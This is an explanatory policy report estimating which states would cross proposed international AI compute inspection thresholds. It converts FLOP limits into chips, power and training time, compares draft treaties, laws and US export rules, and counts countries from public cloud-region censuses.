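# Which states would cross AI inspection thresholds: estimating from the global geography of AI compute

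## What would trigger an inspection, and why the location of AI chips matters

An AI inspection threshold is a number set in an international agreement. If a stock of AI chips, or the computation used for one AI model, exceeds that number, a state must let inspectors in. No such agreement is in force. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a full draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. The question of which states a threshold would reach is therefore hypothetical, but it has an answer for any given number because the chips are already in particular countries.

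### The units

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for training or running AI models. The usual reference is the H100, from the American company Nvidia. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000, or about $31,000 each.

A cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one job. A hundred H100s fit inside a 12-metre container, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Drafters must decide how closely connected chips have to be to count as a cluster. In Scher and colleagues' text, chips form one cluster if they are physically together, share a link faster than 25 gigabits a second (more than connections outside data centers offer), or work on the same job. Three eight-chip servers in one building would therefore form a cluster of 24 chips, even if nobody had wired them together.

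A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 2.5 by 3.1. An H100 performs 989 trillion of them a second when it stores each number in 16 binary digits. A person doing one operation a second, without sleep, would need about 31 million years to do as many.

A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes an AI model. Its size is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, so a slower cluster can complete the same run but takes longer. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s working for about a week complete a run of 10^22 FLOP. That is a small run. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model from early 2025, took about 400 times as many FLOP. Running a finished model to answer users' questions is a separate activity called inference, though most chips that do either training or inference can do both.

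Chips differ in speed, so a simple count would mislead. The H100-equivalent, a unit of computing power equal to one H100, accounts for this difference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research group that tracks AI hardware, divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so ten of them count as 23 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues use 16-bit operations instead, which in most cases makes little difference to the ratios. The peak rates come from specification sheets, and real performance can be lower. The unit is useful for a treaty because both sides can do the same calculation and get the same result. The world held more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents,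 Epoch AI finds* (2026), and they needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses.

### Why inspectors would look at chips

Developers need chips, data and algorithms to make AI. Data and algorithms are impractical to count because they can be sent over a network in minutes or carried on a disk. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes what has become the standard case for focusing on chips: large stocks are detectable, governments can keep them from users, their computing power is measurable, and a few firms dominate their production. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* repeats these four points and adds a fifth, that the most capable AI requires chips.

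The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, describes inspectors who visit data centers, count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras, all of which could begin almost immediately with existing technology. The institute recommends that governments track chips rather than buildings, because many data centers do not train AI.

Power use helps inspectors find large sites but is little help with small ones. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that it needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual enough on such a small building to identify the site in satellite images. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents could belong to a hospital or a supermarket, and a site with 100 has no distinctive features visible from outside.

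So few companies make advanced AI chips and their key inputs that governments can track new chips from the factory. The UN board estimates that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory in those chips, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

The case for counting chips has weaknesses. Training computation is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, as MIRI acknowledges, and better algorithms get more out of the same chips each year. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to spread a large training run over many scattered data centers at little cost, in which case inspectors who visit only the largest sites would miss it. The UN board worries about developers who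 rent chips in another country to avoid controls at home. These objections affect how low the threshold should be, and which country a cluster should count toward, more than whether to count chips at all.

The location of AI chips matters because inspectors need access from the state where the chips are. If an American company owns a hall of chips in Malaysia and rents it to a customer in Japan, Malaysia has to let the inspectors in. Malaysia is the host state, meaning the state on whose territory the chips stand, whoever owns or uses them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 survey of the largest clusters, warns that location does not necessarily determine who uses the computing power, which is a good reason to ask later whether the host state should be responsible for everything in the hall.

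### Two triggers and two duties

An agreement can make a site or state inspectable because it holds more than a set amount of computing power (a possession trigger) or because a training run there exceeds a set number of FLOP (a training-run trigger). Scher and colleagues' draft contains both. Article IV covers training runs above a certain size, and Article V covers clusters above a certain size, however they are used.

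A company can set off one trigger without setting off the other. One that only runs finished models for its customers might hold 50,000 chips and never train anything, which would set off a possession trigger but not a training-run trigger. Conversely, a developer might spread a large training run over sites that each stay below the possession limit. Drafters can also use one trigger to reinforce the other. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the largest cluster exempt from monitoring has 16 H100-equivalents and would need about two years to reach the size of run that the draft forbids.

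Possession triggers and training-run triggers call for different evidence. An inspector can count chips at any time because they stay in place. To verify a training run, the inspector needs activity logs, power measurements or a chance to repeat part of the computation, because the run ends and chips used for training look much like chips doing other work. An outsider can use hardware data to work out which states have crossed a possession trigger, but for a training-run trigger depends a good deal on what developers disclose about their models.

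Crossing a threshold can bring a duty to declare a site to an authority, a duty to admit inspectors, or both, and people confuse the two. Under Article V of Scher and colleagues' draft, each state submits a register of its clusters within 120 days, listing the location, type and quantity of the chips, and updates it at least every 90 days. The draft separately requires the sites to be accessible to physical inspection, perhaps within 12 hours of an international airport. For training runs, the developer's government first reports the plan, then waits for written approval from inspectors at the facility.

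In that draft, a single threshold triggers both declaration and inspection of clusters, but drafters could set two. For one class of chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention, plants must declare at a tenth of the quantity that allows international inspectors to visit, according to UK government guidance (2025). The UN board describes a scheme that doesn't include visits, in which developers notify a government or an international body before a large training run and cloud companies check the notice before providing the chips. An agreement could therefore require declarations from many states but inspections in only a few. States would probably accept declarations more readily, though the UN board notes that even a site's location and capacity may reveal strategically sensitive information.

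Inspectors might also visit places where nobody has declared anything. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into checking the declared uses of chips and making sure there are no undeclared ones. Scher and colleagues provide for challenge inspections, which a state can request when it suspects another. The term "inspected states" covers only states with at least one site or training run above the trigger in question, so it excludes a state that receives a single visit on a false suspicion.

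The length of that list affects staffing as well as diplomacy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 review of verification methods, rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" and as the method with the strongest precedent, but also as labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Scher and colleagues evidently saw this difficulty, since their text forbids states to spread chips across more places than anyone can monitor.

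### By status or by holdings

An older way to settle who gets inspected is to define a class of states and write the duties for that class. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), takes this approach. Article III requires every non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty to accept safeguards, meaning checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency, on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, but places no such duty on nuclear-weapon states. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty doesn't list these states by name, but only five meet the definition (the United States, Russia as heir to the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China). Because the date is fixed, a country that tests its first bomb tomorrow will still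 be a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

A rule that names the states to be inspected requires no estimates, because the list is known at signature and stays the same whatever the states later build. Under a threshold, a state joins the list when it builds a large enough cluster and leaves when it dismantles that cluster. One agreement can use both kinds of rule. Scher and colleagues base the duties on chip holdings and training runs, but they also name the United States and China as the founding members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement, and inspectors from those two countries must approve every monitored training run anywhere.

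A threshold that formally applies to every state could affect two states or a hundred, depending on where it is set. The United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), so a high enough threshold might affect only those two countries, or only the United States. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) compiles an inventory of data centers and their announced expansion plans, and the four largest AI campuses it projects for 2030 are all in the United States (two in Texas, one in Louisiana and one in Pennsylvania). A threshold set at that scale would in practice apply only to the United States.

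The number of states that would cross the threshold grows quickly as the threshold falls. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of cloud regions, the groups of data centers that a provider offers to customers as one location. The count found AI chips for hire in 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware suited to training. It leaves out the private clusters of universities, companies and armed forces. It also cannot show which of the 33 countries would cross a given threshold because, as the OECD's *AI compute* page cautions, such data show whether a type of chip is on offer but not how many there are. Half a million dollars is enough to reach a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. Many banks and universities in middle-income countries could afford that, so a hundred states is a fair but rough guess for that threshold.

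Shares of the world total are a poor guide to which states would trigger an inspection. Xie and colleagues expect the ten largest national markets to hold 93% of AI data center capacity in 2030. The remaining 7% of their 48.5 gigawatts is about 3.4 gigawatts, enough for some 340 sites of 10 megawatts each. The percentage doesn't show whether those sites would be in five more countries or fifty.

The proposals also disagree on the scale at which inspections should start. Baker and colleagues cover only the use of thousands of chips for months, and deliberately exclude smaller activity, while Scher and colleagues start with a cluster small enough to fit in a cupboard.

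### How to estimate the list

An estimator first has to establish whether possession or training triggers an inspection, at what number, and, for possession, whether that number applies to a single site or to the whole country. The estimator then has to convert the number, because drafters may write it in FLOP while the data on countries come in chips, megawatts or names of cloud regions.

The chips can be counted only then, and counting them takes several kinds of sources. Cloud catalogues show where chips are for hire but not how many there are. Inventories of large clusters miss small and secret ones. Sales figures identify buyers, who may install the chips abroad. The counts will disagree, so the next step is to combine them into a range for each threshold and explain why the range is that wide.

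The rule must also specify which state is responsible for the chips. The natural default is to count them by host state, but assigning them to the state of their owner, or of the developer who rents them, would produce a different list. Finally, the list needs a date. Companies open new sites every month and the computation needed for a given level of capability keeps falling, so a list that is right during negotiations may be wrong by the time governments ratify the agreement.

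## Setting the threshold and converting it into chips, power and training time

Legislators, officials and researchers have already set AI thresholds in FLOP for one model, operations per second for one cluster, chips bought by one company and chips shipped to one country. Few of these would trigger an inspection, but they show what drafters might plausibly write. We can convert one kind into another with simple arithmetic and a few assumptions.

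### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues set three limits on training and one on hardware. Their draft agreement bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government must give the agreement's technical body access to the training code and data, along with an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can halt the run if the model starts showing worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP don't need permission.

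The remaining training limit covers post-training, here meaning further training of an existing model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025. Many are free to download, and no government can recall the copies. The draft therefore lets people keep using those models but bans post-training them with more than 10^23 FLOP.

The hardware limit is 16 H100-equivalents. A state must place every larger cluster in a declared facility and accept continuous monitoring there. Owners keep their chips, but the state may have to move a small cluster that exceeds the limit into a bigger data center, and the owner then uses it remotely, as cloud customers do. States must also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, even within their own borders.

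A cluster can cross the hardware limit by its computing power or its memory. Sixteen H100s hold 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and any cluster with more than that is covered even if it is slow. The memory test is meant to stop developers from spreading a forbidden run over many small clusters, but it also affects ordinary equipment. Nvidia's H200 calculates as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Two eight-chip H200 servers therefore only match the computing limit, but they exceed the memory limit with about 2,250 gigabytes. Nvidia's newer B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a single eight-chip server equals about 18 H100s and exceeds the computing limit.

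These thresholds could change after signature, so a state could become subject to inspection without buying more chips. If delay would be dangerous, the head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China must both agree to keep the change.

The 120 days that Article V allows for registering clusters also conflict with the draft's appendix on locating chips, which sets a slower schedule. Under the appendix, clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents would be located on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest only in the second year. If the appendix is more realistic, as seems likely, the states inspected in the first year would be those that cross a threshold of 100 H100-equivalents, regardless of the threshold in the treaty text.

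MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the FLOP limits. The agreement uses FLOP because they can be estimated before a training run begins. Ideally a treaty would limit what AI models can do, but developers learn that only after training, when it may be too late. Nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous model would need, so MIRI proposes limits well below the FLOP used to train the largest models of 2025, which it does not consider dangerous in the relevant sense. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. The lower limit of 10^22 is high enough that hobbyists should not cross it by accident. MIRI admits that higher thresholds would be easier to police, since a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is far more noticeable than one of 10^24 on 1,000, but it gave little weight to this advantage.

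### Other proposals and the rules in force

An earlier draft treaty for a global cap on training computation also bans models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, but starts regulating them at 10^21, a tenth of Scher and colleagues' threshold. States would report their own large concentrations of hardware. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) is much more permissive. An international agency would agree limits with the signatories, and the chips themselves would report their use to the agency. Aguirre suggests caps of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 operations a second for running one. The proposed training caps differ by a factor of a thousand, mostly because their proponents disagree about how close present models are to being dangerous.

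Governments have so far preferred reporting requirements to inspections. Under a rule now in force in the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, and report serious incidents, though it can contest the presumption. The rule applies to models offered in the EU wherever they were trained, so it can cover a model trained in Texas even if no European state hosts any of the chips.

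In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also set a hardware threshold, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes as covering cloud companies with clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second and joined by links faster than 100 gigabits a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

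The 10^26 figure survives in state law. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill with a computation threshold, SB 1047 (Institute for Law & AI, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*), but its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning toward the 10^26, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and makes the largest of them publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same number and is due to take effect in January 2027. Because both are statutes, a president cannot revoke them the way Trump revoked Biden's order.

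None of these laws provides for an independent check of the training computation that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no jurisdiction has a technical means of verifying that these reports are accurate or cover every training run. An inspection agreement would have to provide that verification.

American export controls are the closest equivalent to a threshold for whole countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into tiers. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025), each country in the middle tier, which included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could import the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027. A country that aligned its export controls with those of the US could import up to twice as many. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains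 the dilemma behind the rule, which is that American and allied firms have to build abroad to meet demand, but each foreign site gives China another possible source of diverted chips.

Middle-tier countries could host more chips than the cap allowed, because cloud companies vetted by the US government could build there without using up the allowance, and weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20 did not count toward it. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and write a simpler one.

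A replacement drafted in February 2026 would have required American approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The strictness of the conditions would have depended on how much computing power the buyer wanted, with prior approval needed above 1,000 chips, according to an analysis from Fudan University. Foreign firms seeking up to 100,000 chips would have had to supply government-to-government assurances, and those seeking 200,000 or more might have had to invest in American data centers or provide security guarantees, as Republic World (2026) reported. The department withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026, and Freifeld (2026) noted that the government posting gave no reason.

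The Bureau of Industry and Security did issue a narrower rule that January. Its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced case-by-case licences for the H200 and similar chips. For each model, exporters must certify that they sell China fewer than half as many chips as they have sold in the United States. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* estimates that this allows up to 900,000 H200-equivalents, before counting future American sales. Because the threshold is a ratio, China's allowance grows with American sales of the same chip.

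| Rule or proposal | Quantity | What is counted | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Cluster | Declaration and continuous monitoring | Proposed |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Training run | Prior approval and monitoring | Proposed |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Above 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training older models) | Training run | Ban | Proposed |
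| Earlier draft treaty | 10^21 FLOP; 10^24 FLOP | Model | Regulation; ban | Proposed |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 operations a second | Training a model; running a model | Ban | Proposed |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Model | Notification, testing, incident reports | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Model | Reports to the government | Revoked 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 operations a second | Cluster | Reports to the government | Revoked 2025 |
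| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Model, including later fine-tuning | Incident reports; safety framework from the largest firms | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Model | Safety plans and incident reports | Due January 2027 |
| US export rule of January 2025 | About 50,000 H100s over three years | Whole state | Cap on imports | Rescission announced May 2025 |
| US export draft of 2026 | 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips | Buyer | Approval, then assurances, then investment or guarantees | Withdrawn March 2026 |
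| US rule on H200-class chips | Half of US sales of the same model | Whole state (China) | Cap on licensed exports | Issued January 2026 |

### From FLOP to chips

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) has the formula that connects FLOP with chips, in a plan for auditing how much computation cloud companies provide to each customer:

FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

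Utilization is the fraction of its peak rate that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below one in a large training run because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. A cloud company can measure utilization, but an outsider has to assume a value, and one half is a common, slightly high choice.

An H100 performs at most 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit rate. At half utilization, it performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, so it completes 10^22 FLOP in a run of 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Dividing a threshold by 10^22 gives the number of H100s needed, which is 100 for 10^24 FLOP, 1,000 for the EU's 10^25, 10,000 for California's 10^26 and 100,000 for Aguirre's 10^27.

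In 16-bit precision, the same chip performs about 4.9 × 10^14 useful operations a second at half utilization, or 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP in 116 days. The 10^26 FLOP run therefore needs more chips, about 20,000, solely because the developer chose a different number format. The threshold and the hardware are the same.

The other assumptions matter as much. A developer willing to wait a full year could finish 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit precision with about 3,200 H100s. One that used 16-bit precision, reached 35% utilization and wanted to finish in 116 days would need about 29,000. An estimator who knows only the 10^26 FLOP threshold could defend any figure in that range, which is wide enough to change which states cross it. A careful drafter would therefore specify the precision, utilization and duration alongside the FLOP threshold.

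Developers could also make a training run look smaller by changing its numerical precision, unless the treaty prevents it. Scher and colleagues count either the total operations in whatever format the developer used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation counts in full, although it does less work than a 16-bit one, and a 32-bit operation counts as more than one, so switching formats never makes a run look smaller than it is. The earlier draft treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, which developers of large models now use for little of their training, so its parties would first have to agree on a conversion.

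A customer can also get around the threshold by splitting a training run among several cloud companies and staying under the limit at each. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concludes that audits would probably need a platform on which the companies share their figures. If the companies' data centers are in different countries, no single host state's records would reveal the whole run either.

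### How long each cluster takes

The formula can also be solved for the time a cluster of a given size needs to reach a threshold. Scher and colleagues calculated this for six sizes, assuming 8-bit precision and 50% utilization. The table below restates their results in convenient units and lists their target dates for registering clusters of each size. The 10^26 FLOP column applies the same calculation to the American figure.

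| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 32 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | 3,200 years | Never |

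The shortest times are theoretical, because no developer could divide so small a run efficiently among 100,000 chips, and setup alone would take far longer than two minutes. The long times are more useful. A group with 100 unmonitored chips could secretly complete a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP in under four months. If it had only 16, it would need two years, during which the chips might break, a colleague might reveal the run, or the group might give up.

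### The dispute over sixteen chips

That delay is the main reason for setting the limit at 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues think that anything trained on that many chips in a realistic time is probably harmless, as long as the draft's separate ban on certain AI research also holds. They also expect the limit to affect very few hobbyists, because very few individuals own that many AI chips. They chose not to go lower because small clusters are so hard to find.

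Many readers find a limit of 16 chips far too low. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a cluster of 16 H100s running at half its 16-bit speed would need almost 2,000 years to match them. Since those runs caused no catastrophe, these readers think a treaty could exempt much larger clusters and still keep everyone decades away from danger. One version of the argument sets the limit at 64 chips, so that an unmonitored cluster would still need about 50 years to match the leading models, assuming better algorithms cut the required computation tenfold.

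Scher's team replied that this calculation is for the wrong size of training run, because their draft is meant to prevent runs of 10^24 FLOP, 1/500 of 5 × 10^26. They also pointed out that 8-bit training would halve the 2,000 years. A cluster of 64 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months, which few people would call impractical.

The reply's arithmetic is correct, and exempting 64 chips is too generous if 10^24 FLOP is the right threshold for a ban. But the dispute then depends on the choice of 10^24, which MIRI defends as a precaution. It argues that the same amount of computation will produce more capable models by the time a treaty is in force, and that nobody knows where the danger begins. It does not claim that models trained with 10^24 FLOP are dangerous now. Someone who accepts the uncertainty but thinks the danger is probably several orders of magnitude away will still want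 a higher threshold. Governments may well side with the objectors, since the EU requires only notification and testing at 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which this draft imposes a ban.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest a lower limit of eight of the best chips of 2024 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book whose argument the draft agreement takes up. Scher and colleagues accept that the technical body might one day have to lower the agreement's limit to eight H100-equivalents.

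The more serious difficulty with a limit of 16 is practical. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters that small, and Scher and colleagues are unsure about finding even sites with 1,000 chips. Raising the limit to 64 would not help much, because a cluster of 64 is almost as easy to hide. The draft also has a gap for small clusters. An exempt cluster can pass 10^22 FLOP in about a week, and its owner is supposed to have asked for approval by then, but no inspector is present to notice if the owner has not.

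A threshold of 16 would therefore give two different lists of states. Many states would have a cluster above the threshold, but inspectors could confirm this in rather fewer of them and would depend on the others to declare what they had.

### From chips to power

Power is the easiest quantity to estimate from outside a building, so a drafter might want to set the threshold in megawatts. An H100 draws 700 watts at full load. The server's ordinary processors, fans and network equipment also use power, as does cooling the building. Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-equivalents works out at 1 kilowatt per H100 with everything included, 43% more than the chip alone.

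At that rate, a 116-day training run draws 100 kilowatts for 10^24 FLOP (100 H100s), 1 megawatt for 10^25 FLOP (1,000 H100s) and 10 megawatts for 10^26 FLOP (10,000 H100s). Sixteen H100s draw about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as two home chargers for electric cars.

Newer chips draw more power each but less per H100-equivalent. Nvidia rates each B200 at 1,000 watts in its standard eight-chip server. Adding the same 43% brings that to about 1.4 kilowatts, so 10,000 B200s would draw about 14 megawatts. Each B200 does the work of 2.3 H100s, so it draws about 0.63 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The world's stock in January 2026 gives a similar figure of about 0.67 kilowatts, based on 15 million H100-equivalents drawing 10 gigawatts.

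A 10-megawatt site could thus hold 10,000 H100s or about 7,000 B200s, which are equivalent to about 16,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite surveillance at around 10 megawatts. A site with enough H100s to train a 10^26 model in 116 days is right at that limit. With B200s, the same work takes about 4,400 chips and a little over 6 megawatts, so satellites might miss the site.

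These conversions assume the site is full of AI chips running at full load. Many data centers also hold ordinary servers, and companies often announce power capacity years before they install the hardware to use it. Dividing a site's power capacity by 1 kilowatt per chip gives a reasonable chip count for a hall of H100s but may be badly wrong for a mixed campus.

### How the unit moves the line

For a site full of H100s, the choice of unit makes no difference. Ten thousand chips, 10,000 H100-equivalents, 10 megawatts, and the ability to train a 10^26 model in 116 days all describe the same site. Replace the H100s with newer chips and the four rules come apart. Take a site with 5,000 B200s:

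| Threshold | The site's figure | Inspected? |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 5,000 chips | No |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | About 11,400 H100-equivalents | Yes |
| 10 megawatts | About 7 megawatts | No |
| Able to train 10^26 FLOP in 116 days | Could finish in about 103 days | Yes |

A chip count is the easiest rule to explain and to verify, but it becomes more lenient with every chip generation, because a state can double its computing power by replacing old chips with new ones and still report the same number. An allowance of 200,000 chips permits 200,000 H100-equivalents if the buyer orders H100s and about 455,000 if it orders B200s. A power limit has the same defect, though milder, because chips improve more slowly in efficiency than in speed. A threshold in H100-equivalents avoids the problem as long as the parties keep an agreed table of chip speeds up to date.

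American export authorities use their own unit, total processing performance (TPP), which also accounts for number formats. TPP is a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each input. An H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824 in 16-bit precision and almost the same in 8-bit, because it works twice as fast on numbers half as long. Rhodium Group reports that the 2025 cap was a total of 790 million TPP per country, and dividing that by 15,824 gives the 50,000 H100s. The same cap would have allowed only about 22,000 B200s.

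Executive Order 14110 set its threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second without specifying a numerical precision. That is about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit rate, but about 50,500 at their 8-bit rate, so a cloud company with 70,000 H100s could have argued in good faith that the order did not apply to it.

Whether a threshold applies to single clusters or to a national total can matter more than the unit it uses. A country with ten separate sites of 5,000 H100s each would have nothing to report under a rule covering clusters above 10,000, but it would reach a national limit of 50,000, such as the American cap. Its chips, working together for 116 days, could complete 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as the largest runs of 2025. Thresholds for single clusters are easier to verify, since an inspector needs to see only one building, but a government that wanted to avoid inspection could stay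 below them by building many medium-sized sites. A national limit prevents this, but applying it requires finding every chip in the country, including those in sites far too small to notice from outside.

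## Counting states from public cloud regions

A developer who rents an AI chip from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Alibaba picks its location from a menu, which almost anyone can see by opening an account. Going through all of these menus is an easy way to find out which countries host AI chips. Researchers linked to the Oxford Internet Institute have done it twice.

### The census of October 2023

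*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) covers six large providers: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. Its method has four steps.

1. List every cloud region that each provider offers.
2. Record which AI chips a customer can rent in each region.
3. Class each chip as powerful enough to train large models or suited only to running them.
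4. Assign each region to a country, and grade the country by the best chip in any of its regions.

The researchers looked for five Nvidia chips. They classed the H100 and the A100 (from 2020) as training chips, and the V100 (from 2017) as suited to running trained models. They did not find the other two, the H800 and A800, for rent anywhere. Nvidia had designed these for China in response to American export limits.

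Sweden, for example, counted as a training country because one of its two cloud regions listed A100s, even though the other offered no AI chips.

The six providers had 187 regions in 39 economies, and 101 of those regions offered at least one of the chips. The researchers counted Hong Kong apart from mainland China because its legal system is partly separate and providers list it separately. They sorted the world into three groups.

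| Group | Best chip for hire | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Compute North (17) | A100 or H100 | Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, Hong Kong, India, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States |
| Compute South (13) | V100 | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey |
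| Compute Desert | None | Bahrain, Belgium, Finland, Norway, Philippines, Poland, Qatar, Spain and the United Arab Emirates, which had cloud regions without these chips, and every country with no region |

The chips on offer varied widely within the top group. Only eight American regions and one Dutch region offered H100s. China had more regions with AI chips than the United States (27 against 22), but most of the Chinese regions offered only V100s.

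The team also interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud companies, about why the older chips were so much more widespread. They said that a voice assistant responds slowly if the server is far away, so providers put chips for running models near users. A training job can run on another continent with little drawback, and one interviewee saw no point in copying a large training site in every market. If that is right, more countries will keep crossing a low possession threshold as AI services spread, while large training sites could stay in a few places.

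### The follow-up of 2025

The count of 33 countries that ITPro reported comes from *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), by the same three researchers, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu. They added three European providers (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud), which brought the census's coverage to about 70% of the global cloud market.

| | October 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
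| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
| Countries with training chips | 17 | 24 |
| Countries with chips only for running models | 13 | 9 |
| Regions with AI chips in the United States | 22 | 26 |
| Regions with AI chips in China | 27 | 22 |
| Regions with AI chips in the European Union | 9 | 27 |

The figure of 9 for the European Union in 2023 is the sum of its member states' counts. The census gives 11, apparently because its total includes Switzerland and Turkey.

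The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* puts the 2025 total at 32 countries. Deloitte quotes the Oxford research as finding 34, but agrees that 24 have training chips. An error of one country either way hardly matters here.

The number of countries with AI chips for hire rose from 30 in 2023 to 33 in 2025. Argentina, Chile and Peru left the list in that time, leaving Brazil as the only South American country, so at least six other countries must have joined. The three that left had offered nothing better than V100s. Either the providers retired these old chips or the researchers stopped counting them, and either could also explain China's fall from 27 regions to 22. The second possibility would be a problem for estimates, because a country could then drop off the list while its chips were still running.

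### How the choice of chips and providers changes the count

The 2023 data include a separate figure for each type of chip, so anyone can redraw the line and count again.

| Chips that put an economy on the list | Economies | With Hong Kong counted as part of China |
|---|---|---|
| H100 only | 2 | 2 |
| H100 or A100 | 17 | 16 |
| H100, A100 or V100 | 30 | 29 |

Moving the V100 into the training class adds 13 economies, and moving the A100 out removes 15. The list can therefore have anywhere from 2 to 30 economies, depending only on which chips are classed as training chips. Drawing the line at the A100 was reasonable in 2023, but it reflected a judgement about which chips suited that year's models.

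Adding the three European providers made far less difference. The Decoder reports that they ran 6 of the 132 regions with AI chips in 2025, so leaving them out would remove at most six countries from the count. The real effect was probably smaller, since the three companies come from Switzerland, Germany and France, which were all already on the 2023 list.

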